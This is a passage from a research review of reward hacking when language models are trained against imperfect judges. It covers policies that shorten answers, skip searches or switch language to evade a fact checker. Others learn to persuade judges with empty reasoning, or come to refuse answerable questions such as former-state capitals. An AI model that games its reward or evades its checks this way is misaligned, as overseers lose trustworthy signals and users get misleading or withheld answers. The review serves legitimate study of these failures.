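The verifiers at Meta and in Tong Chen's study retrieved their own evidence. In Ji and colleagues' medical system, the policy decided whether to search a library of medical texts, and the checker compared the policy's answer with whatever the search returned. The policy could therefore influence what the checker could refute.

In the version that caused the most trouble, GPT-4o-mini divided each answer into claims and labelled each one supported, neutral or contradicted. The labels counted +1, 0 and −1.5, weighted by the checker's confidence, and the system averaged them over the claims. It then used the average to raise or lower a base reward for resembling a reference answer:

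reward = base reward × (1 + checker's average) + format penalty

At full confidence, an answer with three supported claims and one contradicted claim averages (3 − 1.5)/4 = 0.375. An answer with a single supported claim gets 1, so the policy can raise its score by making fewer claims.

The base reward did little to prevent this in long answers because of how it was weighted. It combined exact match with the reference, word overlap and a format score that reached its maximum at 80 characters. Free-text answers almost never match a reference of several hundred characters exactly, and the untrained model's overlap score averaged 0.19. With the published weights, an answer with average overlap would get about 0.05 from overlap and 0.17 from format, so most of its base reward would come from reaching 80 characters.

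Ji and colleagues responded to each shortcut with a change to the training:

| Training set-up | What the policy did |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini as checker | Average answer length fell from 394 characters to 130 |
| Added a penalty for very short answers | Length recovered to 216 characters, but 98% of answers involved no search |
| Added a bonus for searching | 96.6% searched, but average length fell back to 141 characters |
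| Added limits on searches and turns, based on the question's estimated difficulty | 64.4% of answers were in Chinese |
| Added an instruction to answer in English | The Chinese answers disappeared |

Shorter answers are a form of omission. When the policy skips the search, it still makes claims, but the checker has no documents that could contradict them. Of all the behaviour in these studies, this comes closest to making claims unrefutable. Switching to Chinese may have served the same purpose, since the checker's instructions were in English and Ji and colleagues suspect that it found fewer contradictions in Chinese text. They did not test this directly or report how many of the unsearched or Chinese answers were false. The Chinese-speaking policy had not lost the ability to answer, since its English answers overlapped with the references more than those of any other set-up.

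In the paper's main text, each countermeasure exposes the next shortcut, but an appendix describes a run without countermeasures in which all three shortcuts appeared in turn. After the checker's reward levelled off around step 50, answers became shorter around step 60, searches declined around step 110 and non-English text appeared around step 140. If that run is typical, the countermeasures did not cause the later shortcuts, and a developer who stopped watching after the answers became shorter would have missed the other two.

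The team trained each set-up only once, so it is hard to know whether the run is typical. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward during training and also measured the share of supported claims at the end, so its 86% figure for the policy trained on that reward is not independent evidence of grounding.

A small classifier trained on clinical notes supported 54% of claims from the same policy and produced none of these shortcuts. Ji and colleagues conclude that a moderately approving checker is safer than a strongly approving one. But when the same classifier trained a different policy, Qwen3-4B, it supported 85% of claims and the policy still did not collapse, so the approval rate alone doesn't predict exploitation. Answer quality, measured by similarity to reference answers, was also close under the two checkers, at 0.600 and 0.591, a difference the team considers within the range of noise.

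### False claims that escape checking

None of these factuality rewards clearly taught a policy to invent more. The nearest evidence comes from a reward that did not check facts. As a baseline, Chen, Asai and colleagues trained their policies on a language model's rating of overall quality, from 0 to 10. The share of incorrect claims rose for both policies on both sets of long answers:

| Policy | Questions | Before training | After training |
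|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Biographies | 76.2% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Varied subjects | 47.6% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Biographies | 81.9% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Varied subjects | 50.5% | 53.7% |

In one example, when the team corrected a factual error in a response, the judge raised its score by only 0.1 and seemed to give more weight to thorough coverage. This may explain the increases, since a policy trained on such ratings could gain by elaborating beyond the facts it has learned. The increases are small, however, and "incorrect" here again includes claims that the evidence fails to support. On short questions, where there is little room to elaborate, the share of wrong answers fell slightly for both policies.

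Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a policy to answer questions about long stories. The reward model did not see the story, so it could judge only how plausible an answer and its supporting argument sounded. After training, the policy was no more accurate, but people who had a few minutes to check each answer accepted wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often.

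Critics later objected that the judge's lack of access to the story was a flaw in the set-up, not a normal feature of training on human feedback. A judge that cannot see a text cannot reward faithfulness to it, so the policy had little to learn except how to sound convincing. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about training in which the judge can read the source. But a reference-free judge asked about an obscure botanist normally has no source text either.

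## Which of the judge's errors carry over to new questions

A reference-free judge may accept a false statement about an obscure botanist or reject a true one. The damage is small if training then changes only what the policy writes about her, but a handful of wrong verdicts could affect thousands of answers if it changes what the policy writes about every obscure person. Yue and Vance's trivia study is the most direct test of how far such errors spread on factual questions. It varied the judge, its strictness and individual verdicts across 814 training runs.

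### A policy that may say "I don't know"

Two policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, answered short questions from memory. An answer scored 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" scored 0.5, so answering had a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer. Each run trained the policy on 750 questions from one of three sets: TriviaQA (quiz questions), PopQA (facts about well-known people, places and works) or NQ-open (questions that people typed into Google). The researchers then tested the policy on about 750 other questions from the same set. Training lasted 120 GRPO steps, or about five passes through the questions, and included a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

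The main judges were five models of 8 to 13 billion parameters, each from a different developer, that graded without a reference. For comparison, some runs used an answer key, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 without a reference, or the Qwen judge with a reference. Other runs used artificial graders whose errors the researchers placed by hand.

At the default threshold of 0.5, the Qwen judge accepted so many answers that the policies trained with it learned to answer every question. Yue and Vance therefore raised each judge's threshold until it accepted as many of the untrained policy's answers as were correct according to the answer key, then only half of them, then only 35%.

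Strictness has a cost that no amount of knowledge removes. If a share ρ of the answers is correct and the judge accepts a share A, it must reject at least this share of the correct ones:

unavoidable rejections = 1 − A/ρ

On PopQA, 83% of Llama's answers were correct. At its strictest setting, the Qwen judge accepted only 37% of all the answers, so even if everything it accepted was correct, it had to reject at least 55% of the correct answers. It rejected 56%. The number of correct answers it rejected was therefore almost entirely due to the setting, though which ones it rejected depended on its assessment of each answer.

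### Wrong answers stay with their question

This study shows a policy adopting false statements because the judge accepted them, which the mathematics experiments did not show. On PopQA, with the judges at their default threshold, training led the policy to answer between 7 and 19 of every 100 training questions with a wrong answer that the judge accepted and that the policy had not given before.

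Yue and Vance confirmed the cause with an artificial grader that accepted 35% of all possible wrong answers, chosen by an arbitrary formula so there was no pattern to learn. They looked at wrong answers that the untrained Llama had given in 2 to 7 of 32 attempts. Such an answer became the policy's final answer 20.7% of the time if the grader accepted it and 0.5% of the time if it didn't.

Little of this effect carried over to new questions. On the training questions, the judge that had trained a policy accepted the policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the gap was only 3 points. The artificial grader accepted 83–85% of its policies' wrong answers to training questions and 35–36% of their wrong answers to new ones, the rate expected by chance.

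Memorising a wrong answer also took repetition. The first time the policy returned to a question, the share of its wrong answers that the judge accepted rose by 12 points, and by the fifth visit it had risen by 24 to 28 points. Training for 100 more steps with the same number of visits added at most 3 points. A developer with enough questions to use each one only once can therefore expect to avoid most of these memorised wrong answers.

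Gupta and Joshi describe a similar result in programming, where tests for particular problems let some incorrect programs pass. The faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20.

Lenient judging still led to more wrong answers on new questions. After training with the Qwen judge at its default threshold, Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new PopQA questions, compared with 11 after training with the answer key. This was because it had never learned to say "I don't know", not because it had learned new falsehoods about these questions.

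### Patterns that the policy can recognise

To compare different kinds of error, Yue and Vance divided each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions:

| What the grader did | Share of the effect that reached new questions |
|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers picked by an arbitrary formula | 1% |
| Rejected correct answers to a random half of each kind of question | 4% |
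| Accepted wrong answers that other judges accepted less often | 9% |
| Accepted wrong answers, including those that all the judges accept | 26% |
| Rejected correct answers because its threshold was strict | 17–27% |
| Accepted wrong answers if they were long | 67% |
| Rejected most correct answers to certain kinds of question | 77–87% |

An error carries over to new questions if the policy can detect, from the question or its own answer, when the judge will make it. Length is one example, because a policy can lengthen any answer. Trained with the OLMo judge, Llama roughly doubled the length of its NQ-open answers, writing full sentences instead of a few words. The longer answers helped it correct earlier mistakes. Of the questions it had previously got wrong and still answered, it got about a third right, compared with 12% after training with the answer key. Yue and Vance read 14 of these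 newly correct answers and found that most were plain corrections, although a few had been graded generously.

The policy can also learn to guess on the kinds of questions where its judge accepts wrong answers. On new questions where only its own judge would have accepted the wrong answer, a policy answered more often, though the increase was only 23–35% as large as in training. It did not learn the particular falsehoods the judge would have accepted.

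Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation from mathematics. They compared the direction in which imperfect rewards would move a model with the direction given by the answer key, scoring the match from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite). The score stayed at about 1 when 20% of the rewards were flipped at random. When a rule based on answer length determined which rewards were flipped, the score fell to 0.29 with 20% flipped and −0.13 with 31% flipped. Each training step combines many questions, so unrelated errors push the model in different directions and mostly cancel, while errors that follow a common rule add up. Wilson and colleagues expect this cancelling to weaken when training returns to the same questions, which fits the memorised answers in Yue and Vance's runs.

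### How twelve verdicts removed a category

Yue and Vance noticed in their training data that the judges often rejected correct answers about the capitals of states that no longer exist. They wrote a test with 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which appeared in training. Before training, Llama knew the capitals of 187 of the former states and all the present-day ones. With the Qwen judge at its strictest setting, training went as follows:

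1. The PopQA training set had 17 questions about the capital of a former state, and Llama answered 12 of them correctly.
2. The judge rejected 11 of the 12 answers. It gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the right capital for the Roman Republic, but at this setting it accepted only answers that it rated above 98%.
3. Each rejected answer earned 0, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. In a group with six rejected answers and two of "I don't know", the advantages are −0.54 and 1.62. They would be the same if "I don't know" earned the full reward, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.
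4. After training, Llama said "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had known, including those of the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia. It still answered 99% of the present-day questions.

When the researchers prevented the trained Llama policy from writing "I don't know", it gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had previously failed to name, so training had not removed this information from the model.

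Strictness accounts for part of the loss. Yue and Vance trained Llama using the answer key but rejected enough correct answers at random to make refusals equally frequent. Llama then refused about half of the questions about capitals of former states, compared with 89–98% after training with the four strict judges tested on the capitals. The Qwen policy refused 19% and 53–82%, respectively.

The most convincing experiment changed only the twelve verdicts. The researchers copied the Qwen judge's rejections at the more lenient setting that matched the answer key's acceptance rate, then set its verdicts on the twelve answers by hand. Llama refused an average of 5% of the test questions about former-state capitals in three runs with all twelve answers accepted, and 90% in three runs with all twelve rejected. The highest rate in the first group was 13% and the lowest in the second was 79%, so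 the difference is far larger than the variation between runs. In a stricter version of the experiment, rejecting only four of the twelve raised Llama's refusals from 31% to 85% and the Qwen policy's from 15% to 41%.

Policies also treated the two kinds of question more differently than their judges did. At its strictest setting, the OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The policy it trained refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones. One possible reason is that "I don't know" earns half the reward of an accepted answer. A policy that could recognise only the kind of question would earn the most by refusing every question of that kind if the judge accepts fewer than half of its answers, and answering them all otherwise. But when Yue and Vance predicted the differences between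 judges from expected reward alone, their predictions were less accurate than using the average for every judge.

The same thing happened with a second category, questions of the form "In what country is X?". On 2,569 additional PopQA questions, the strictly judged Llama policies refused 83% of the country questions that the untrained Llama had reliably answered correctly. Policies trained with equally strict random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%. But at the more lenient matched setting, the judges caused no more loss on these questions than random rejections did.

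Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments seem to support the opposite conclusion. When their verifier rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting symbol, training was slower but reached about the same accuracy. The results may differ because the policy could earn the reward by writing the same sum in another format, but it had no other way to name Rome as the capital, which left "I don't know" as the only reply that reliably earned the reward.

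### Why the averages hide the loss

A developer who watches accuracy and the refusal rate could easily miss a lost category. These are the results for Llama on new PopQA questions, with the Qwen judge at four levels of strictness. The score is the training reward recomputed from the truth, so that a correct answer earns 100 points and "I don't know" earns 50:

| Source of the reward | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score | Former-state capitals refused |
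|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 79% | 11% | 10% | 83.7 | 2% |
| Judge, default threshold | 81% | 18% | 1% | 81.7 | 0% |
| Judge, accepts as many as the key | 68% | 6% | 26% | 81.0 | 42% |
| Judge, accepts half | 50% | 2% | 48% | 74.3 | 88% |
| Judge, accepts about 35% | 38% | 0% | 61% | 69.0 | 98% |

At the threshold in the third row, the policy gives a third as many wrong answers as at the default threshold and scores almost the same, but it no longer correctly names 42% of the former-state capitals it previously got right. That loss is an average over five runs, which ranged from 10% to 68%. With two of the other judges, Llama lost only 3% and 7% at the same setting. Moderate strictness therefore causes a loss on average, but its size is hard to predict for any one run.

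The category is also too small to affect the averages much. Only 11 of the 750 ordinary test questions asked for a former-state capital that Llama could name. Refusing a correct answer lowers the score on that question by 50 points, so refusing all 11 lowers the average by 11 × 50 / 750, or about 0.7 points.

Across all three question sets, policy models refused questions they could answer no more often with strict judges than with equally strict random rejection (25.5 versus 26.6 refusals per 100 questions). With the judges, however, the refusals were concentrated in subjects where the judges were more likely to reject answers. A majority vote of five judges caused the same loss, and only counting refusals by kind of question would have revealed it.

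Answer keys can cause a similar problem. On NQ-open, the string-matching key wrongly rejected many correct answers across all kinds of question, and the policies learned to refuse in general. Llama refused 70% of new questions and scored slightly below the untrained model. Four of six Qwen runs answered "I don't know" to everything. When forced to answer, those four policies were right on only 4% of questions, compared with 26% before training, so in this case they had lost knowledge as well as learned to refuse.

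*KARL* (2026), which trained the same Llama model on Natural Questions, the source of NQ-open, identifies a reason refusal can become the dominant reply. The model learned about refusing mostly from groups of replies that contained only wrong answers and refusals. Only refusals earn any reward in such a group, and an answer key that rejects correct answers creates more of these groups.

### Rewarding a policy for agreeing with itself

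If a judge's errors about single facts don't carry over to new questions, its knowledge of single facts might not either. To test this, Yue and Vance compared the trained policies with the untrained policy under a simple rule. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy and withheld an answer where the samples agreed least, refusing exactly as often as the trained policy did. Training with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule on average. Training with Sonnet scored 0.3 above it, and training with the reference-guided judge 1.0 above, but neither gain was distinguishable from zero. After allowing for changes that training causes anyway, the graders' knowledge corrected about one answer in a hundred.

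Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a similar result about which answers to withhold in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. They compared TruthRL, which trains a model to refuse, with an untrained model whose answers they withheld when repeated samples differed in meaning. At equal refusal rates, the untrained model had been wrong on 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL refused and 84.6% of those that the sampling method withheld.

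However, they found a larger improvement in the answers themselves. Training for accuracy alone raised the share of correct answers on test questions by 2.4 to 5.9 points. Two of their three policies were the same models that Yue and Vance used, but here the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, which may have given training more to improve. The estimate of one answer in a hundred is therefore best read as a result for short answers without reasoning.

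Since the judges' knowledge added so little, Yue and Vance tried a reward that used none of it. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the key. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". Across six pairings of policy and question set, training with this reward scored 0.2 points lower on average than training with the real answer key (95% interval 1.1 below to 0.7 above). None of the 18 runs ended in general refusal. The policies also still answered most questions about the capitals of former states, refusing 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama).

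The method works only if agreement is a reasonable sign of correctness. Yue and Vance define a policy's calibration point as the number of agreeing samples at which its answers are right half the time. In five of the six pairings, this point was between 8 and 23. For Qwen on TriviaQA it was 29, because the policy often repeated the same wrong answer. Answers with 20 to 25 agreeing samples were right only 47% of the time, but the method rewarded them all. The policy learned to answer nearly everything and scored 3.4 points below the answer key. Raising the threshold to 27 agreeing samples closed the gap in two runs.

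The method still needs some labels, because choosing the right number takes questions with known answers. Even 100 labelled questions gave only a rough estimate, usually between 15 and 31 for Qwen on TriviaQA. Better graders also still scored higher than the self-agreement method on average, Sonnet by 2.0 points and the reference-guided judge by 3.1.

In mathematics, Wilson and colleagues found a clearer advantage for the answer key. Rewarding the majority answer moved the model in almost the same direction at each step as rewarding the correct answer, but after 20 steps the model's majority answer was correct on 77.2% of test problems, compared with 84.5% after training with the key. Gupta and Joshi report that such rewards eventually collapse in long training. In one run, the accuracy of the majority-vote reward fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising.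 Yue and Vance fixed their votes before training, so agreement among later answers could not change the reward, and they stopped after 120 steps. Their task was also easier for this method because the policy mainly had to learn when to answer rather than how to find better answers.

### False beliefs about single facts

These results are partly reassuring about policies that learn their judge's factual errors. A policy rewarded for saying that Napoleon was unusually short may memorise the claim, but this should not make it repeat unrelated legends that the judge also rates as true. However, it could still repeat the false claim when a user asks about Napoleon in other words. The test questions mostly concerned other facts, so they provide little evidence about whether this happens.

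Falsehoods that several judges accept are more concerning than errors peculiar to one judge. The effect of shared errors carried over to new questions at 26%, compared with 9% for those of a single judge, although the form of the answer and the kind of question explained half to two thirds of the shared effect. A false belief that works as a general rule could carry over further. For example, if a judge tended to accept a country's capital as the birthplace of anyone from that country, a policy could give that answer in thousands of biographies. No experiment here tested such a belief, but the policies learned patterns that they could recognise in new questions.

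Many of the policy's false beliefs also predate training. Yue and Vance examined new questions on which at least 20 of the untrained policy's 32 samples had agreed on a wrong answer. Policies trained with the answer key still answered half of these questions wrongly, refused 45% and answered only 5% correctly. Policies trained on self-agreement answered 66% wrongly. Training on self-agreement rewards any answer the policy gives consistently, whether true or false, so it avoids the judge's false beliefs but not the policy's own.

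The penalty for drifting from the starting model may have done much to keep the judge's errors from carrying over to new questions. Training changed 8–17% of the policies' answers to new questions with the penalty and 22–94% without it. In two Llama runs without the penalty and with a lenient judge, accuracy on new questions fell from 74.9% to 38.6%. In another run without it, a small Granite policy answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted. Developers who train without this penalty, as Wilson and colleagues did, can't assume that a falsehood the judge accepts in training will appear only in answers to the training questions.

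Yue and Vance repeated the main measurements with three smaller policies and mostly found the same division, but the wrongful rejections spread less. No other team has repeated the experiment with the capitals. All the answers were a few words long. The one attempt to extend the work to open-ended requests ended before any training because the judges' wrongful rejections there were not concentrated in particular categories. In a long biography, a policy can leave out just the one claim that a judge might reject. If a judge tends to wrongly reject one kind of fact, that detail might be missing from every biography, which would be harder to notice than a refusal.

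## Combining several judges

To compensate for one judge's blind spots, a developer can add other judges and reward an answer only if all of them accept it. If the judges' errors are independent, their false-positive rates multiply, so three judges that each accept half of all wrong answers would together accept only an eighth of them.

### Three judges and the same wrong answers

The errors of Zhou's judges were far from independent. Before self-play, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B had false-positive rates of 65.1%, 48.0% and 76.4%. Independent errors would give a joint rate of about 24%, the product of the three, but the measured joint rate was 43.8%.

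A panel that requires unanimity can never accept more wrong answers than its strictest member does. Llama alone therefore guaranteed a rate of at most 48.0%, and the other two judges lowered it by only four points. Zhou's figures also imply how many correct answers each option accepted:

| | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama alone, before self-play | 48.0% | 75.0% |
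| All three judges, before self-play | 43.8% | 74.9% |
| Llama alone, after self-play | 56.8% | 65.0% |
| All three judges, after self-play | 55.2% | 63.8% |

On these answers, a panel from three model families was little better than its strictest member. The correlations behind this result were only moderate, between 0.29 and 0.38 for any two judges' verdicts on wrong answers after self-play.

A panel did better on Zhou's programming problems. Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B unanimously accepted 16.4% of the wrong programs. That is 2.4 times the rate expected if their errors were independent, but well below the 25.7% that Qwen3-8B, the strictest of the three, accepted when judging alone. Zhou does not report how many correct programs the panel rejected.

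### Why approvals don't multiply

Zhou's explanation is that all the judges respond to the same thing, namely how right an answer looks. Let s stand for this plausibility and qᵢ(s) for the probability that judge i accepts a wrong answer with plausibility s. If no judge becomes less likely to accept as s rises, and the judges' verdicts are otherwise independent, then:

joint false-positive rate = E[ q₁(s) · q₂(s) · q₃(s) ] ≥ E[q₁(s)] · E[q₂(s)] · E[q₃(s)]

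E is the average over all wrong answers, so the right-hand side is the product of the three judges' separate rates. The panel can do no better than that product, and it does worse whenever the judges tend to accept the same wrong answers.

Suppose that half of the wrong answers look implausible and each of three judges accepts 20% of them. The other half look plausible, and each judge accepts 80%. Each judge's false-positive rate is 50%, but the joint rate is 26% instead of 12.5%. If training then makes all the wrong answers plausible, every voting rule gets worse:

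| Rule | Half the wrong answers plausible | All plausible |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 50% | 80% |
| All three must accept | 26% | 51% |
| At least two must accept | 50% | 90% |
| At least one must accept | 74% | 99% |

Zhou proves that this holds for any rule under which an extra approval never turns an acceptance into a rejection. As an answer becomes more plausible, each judge's verdict can change only from rejection to acceptance, so the same is true of the panel's verdict. If every judge is almost certain to accept an answer, the panel is too.

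The proof assumes that every judge's approval rises with the same signal, plausibility. This need not hold for a judge with different evidence. A judge with access to the botanist's letters could reject the claim about the winter in Trieste however convincing it sounds. If this judge accepts 5% of wrong answers and the panel must be unanimous, the panel accepts at most 5%. Under a majority rule, two judges without the letters can outvote it. But a panel that must be unanimous also rejects every correct answer that this judge wrongly rejects, and Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore's "unsupported" labels were often wrong.

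### How many judges a panel is worth

Instead of counting votes, a developer can average the judges' scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse this case. For J judges whose errors have the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ:

variance of the average error = σ² · [ 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J ]

effective number of judges = J / [ 1 + ρ(J − 1) ]

The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally accurate. It cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many judges the developer adds. Three recent studies applied the same formula to panels of language models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) covers a labelling task, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) judgements of preferred and rejected responses, and *SynthAVE* (2026) labels for products in online shops.

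| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 (implied) | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. In about half of these shared errors, the judges wrongly chose the label "contradiction". That is a worrying weakness for judges that check claims against documents, although the study did not use these judges to train a policy.

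Measuring disagreement among judges can't reveal an error they all share. If every judge overrates an answer by 0.3, their scores are identical to those accurate judges would give an answer that is 0.3 better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish a shared error from a real difference in quality. Detecting a shared error therefore requires outside information about quality.

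They also bound the damage from best-of-N selection. Apart from any constant bias, the panel's expected overstatement of the chosen answer is at most √(2v · ln N), where v bounds the variance of the panel's average error. Adding judges lowers this bound by reducing v, but adding candidates raises it. With an error correlation of 0.34, even an unlimited panel choosing among 3,500 answers has the same bound as a single judge choosing among 16. The actual overstatement may be smaller, but the bound suggests that a long enough search can cancel the panel's advantage.

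### Training against a panel

The wrong answers in Zhou's table came from a policy trained against only one of the three judges, Qwen3-4B. Acceptance by all three judges still rose from 43.8% to 55.2% in the run with the smallest increase, and to 65% on average across the three runs. Of the 255 answers that all three judges newly accepted after training, 117 were to questions on which no judge had accepted the policy's earlier answer.

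Zhou then used the panel as the reward, accepting an answer only if all three judges approved it. Over three runs, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. By the end, the panel accepted correct answers only six percentage points more often than wrong ones.

Zhou also had Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, grade the answers, and its false-positive rate rose from 56% to 85%. The rise should have been much smaller if the policy had learned tricks specific to the three judges that rewarded it. When the policy trained against Qwen3-4B alone, the 14B judge's rate rose from 57% to 77%, so the panel may even have pushed the policy towards errors that fool more judges. This comparison is loose because the 77% comes from the mildest run and a larger set of questions, and because Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as one of the panel's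 members.

GRPO could add to the problem, because an accepted answer gets a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group pass. The panel lets fewer wrong answers through, but each one that passes has a larger effect on training.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested a panel of judges with a variant of GRPO. They trained a policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, on GSM8K problems, using as the reward a judge's probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. With the policy as its own judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did with an answer key. When training continued well past that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with stock assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or repeated the final answer over and over.

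The team then averaged the verdicts of four judges: the policy itself, Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. They averaged the logarithms of the probabilities, so a single confident rejection sharply lowered the combined score. This came closer to requiring unanimity than an ordinary average would. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the policy again learned to produce the same kind of empty reasoning, and most of the judges accepted it.

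### A jury with shared doubts

Judges on a panel can also wrongly reject the same correct answers. Yue and Vance used four judges from four developers. At the judges' strictest setting, when one judge rejected a correct PopQA answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time, compared with 17–29% when that judge accepted a correct answer.

Yue and Vance built a jury of five judges that needed three votes to accept an answer, and made it as strict as the single judges. The jury rejected 11 of the 12 former-state capitals that the Qwen policy got right in training and 10 of the 12 that the Llama policy got right. After training, the Qwen policy refused to give 85% of the former-state capitals it had known, and the Llama policy refused to give 95%. These losses were about as large as under the worst single judges, so the vote protected neither policy.

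Yet the jury was better than its members at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Its AUC was 0.96 on the Qwen policy's answers, compared with 0.90–0.94 for the single judges, and 0.90 on the Llama policy's answers, compared with 0.82–0.87. The jury lost this advantage under the strict setting, which forced it to reject many correct answers, specifically those in which its members shared low confidence.

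The jury would be more useful if it were less strict. Yue and Vance calculated that if it accepted only as many wrong answers as single judges do at a moderate setting, it would reject 16% of the Qwen policy's correct answers instead of 26–29%, and 30% of Llama's instead of 41–43%. It would also reject only two of the twelve capitals for Qwen and four for Llama. Policies trained with judges that rejected two or fewer capitals had lost at most 12% of the category, while those trained with judges that rejected four to six had lost between 5% and 65%. The looser jury might therefore have prevented most of the Qwen policy's loss, but Yue and Vance did not train with it.

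### Earlier results with reward models

Researchers first tried panels with reward models, which learn from human comparisons to score responses. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) built each panel member from a copy of the same pretrained model. The copies differed only in a randomly initialised final layer and the sample of comparisons used for fine-tuning. The results were disappointing, and Gleave and Irving suspected that the shared pretrained model was the cause.

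Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) had more success in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a separate "gold" reward model to stand in for true quality, and by that measure several reward models almost always worked better than one. In best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 answers, quality did not fall if they used the lowest score in the panel or penalised disagreement. In reinforcement learning, those two methods reduced the decline in quality but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. Simple averaging failed in best-of-N selection when a quarter of the training labels were wrong.

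Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion. They compared panels of models pretrained from different random seeds with panels of models that differed only in fine-tuning. Pretraining stopped before any model had gone through all the data, so models with different pretraining seeds were also trained on different text. The panels with different pretraining seeds gave better results in reinforcement learning, but in the words of the paper's subtitle, they "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking.

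Even slight differences between judges can help. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one reward model with three output layers worked about as well as three full models, and both reduced the decline seen with a single reward model. A panel can average out errors caused by chance differences in fine-tuning, even if its members share almost everything else. Errors from text that all the members were trained on, such as widespread false beliefs, are more likely to remain.

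### Judges built in different ways

If shared training text is the problem, a different design may not solve it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. Decision models write no text and only return a probability for each permitted verdict. The language models were smaller, cheaper ones from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All the judges rated the same 5,003 response-criterion pairs, which humans had also rated.

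The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of graded ratings and checked the three language models' verdicts on the same pairs. The language models repeated Jev's wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with an expected rate of 50.3%, based on how often each model gave that wrong verdict on other pairs with the same criterion and human rating. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

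Some of these errors may be matters of opinion. In the sets with several human raters per item, the raters had disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. The Decider is also less independent than its design suggests, since it is a fine-tuned Qwen model and its developers used an OpenAI model to label some of its training data. But no jury significantly outperformed its most accurate member in any condition the team tried, including higher reasoning effort and more expensive models.

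On essays by language learners, the Decider did differ from the other judges. One version matched the human rating on 51% of the pairs, about as often as one human rater matched the rest, while the three language models matched it on 14–30%. Combining the judges still did not help, because weaker judges' votes mostly add errors when one judge is much better than the others. Using the Decider for confident verdicts and a language model for the rest was less accurate than using the better version of the Decider alone.

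### Where panels helped

The clearest success for a panel of language models is in *SynthAVE*, where 21 judges, each a combination of a model and a prompt, together outperformed every individual judge. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. By the formula above, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to 1.9 independent judges if they came from one family and 2.9 if they came from different families. Adding a new family therefore helped more than adding another prompt. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a similar difference between same-family and different-family judges in one dataset, but the ten judges there were still equivalent to only 3.4 independent ones.

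These panels labelled fixed data, and no policy was learning to get past them. Using judges from different model families seems to help with labelling and with choosing a less strict threshold, as Yue and Vance's looser jury suggests. It did not stop the collapse in either experiment that trained a policy against such a mix of judges.

When Rentschler and Roberts went back to a single judge but included the correct answer in its prompt for a small share of the training questions, the decline in accuracy largely stopped. Accuracy stayed stable through the extended training when 10% of the prompts included the answer, and declined only slightly when 1% did.

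Surprisingly few reference answers were enough, possibly because of the form of the reward. On a question without a reference, a policy that has learned to persuade the judge gets nearly the same reward for every answer, so it learns little. When there is a reference, the judge might give a wrong answer a "Yes" probability of 0.001 instead of 0.99, which changes the reward from −0.01 to −6.9. Any correct answer in that group then gets a very large advantage. If this is the reason, a reward of 1 or 0 would require reference answers for more than 1% of questions. The experiment also used arithmetic, where one habit of empty reasoning can fool the judge on every question, so a few known answers can discourage it everywhere. They would do less against a false belief about Napoleon's height unless one of them covered that fact.

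## Making the judge find the answer or the error independently

Adding judges did little to catch wrong answers that looked right to all of them. Zhou's remedy is to have the judge answer the question independently and accept the policy's answer only if the two answers match. Other teams have let the judge reason at greater length or had a second model search for the error.

### An answer before the verdict

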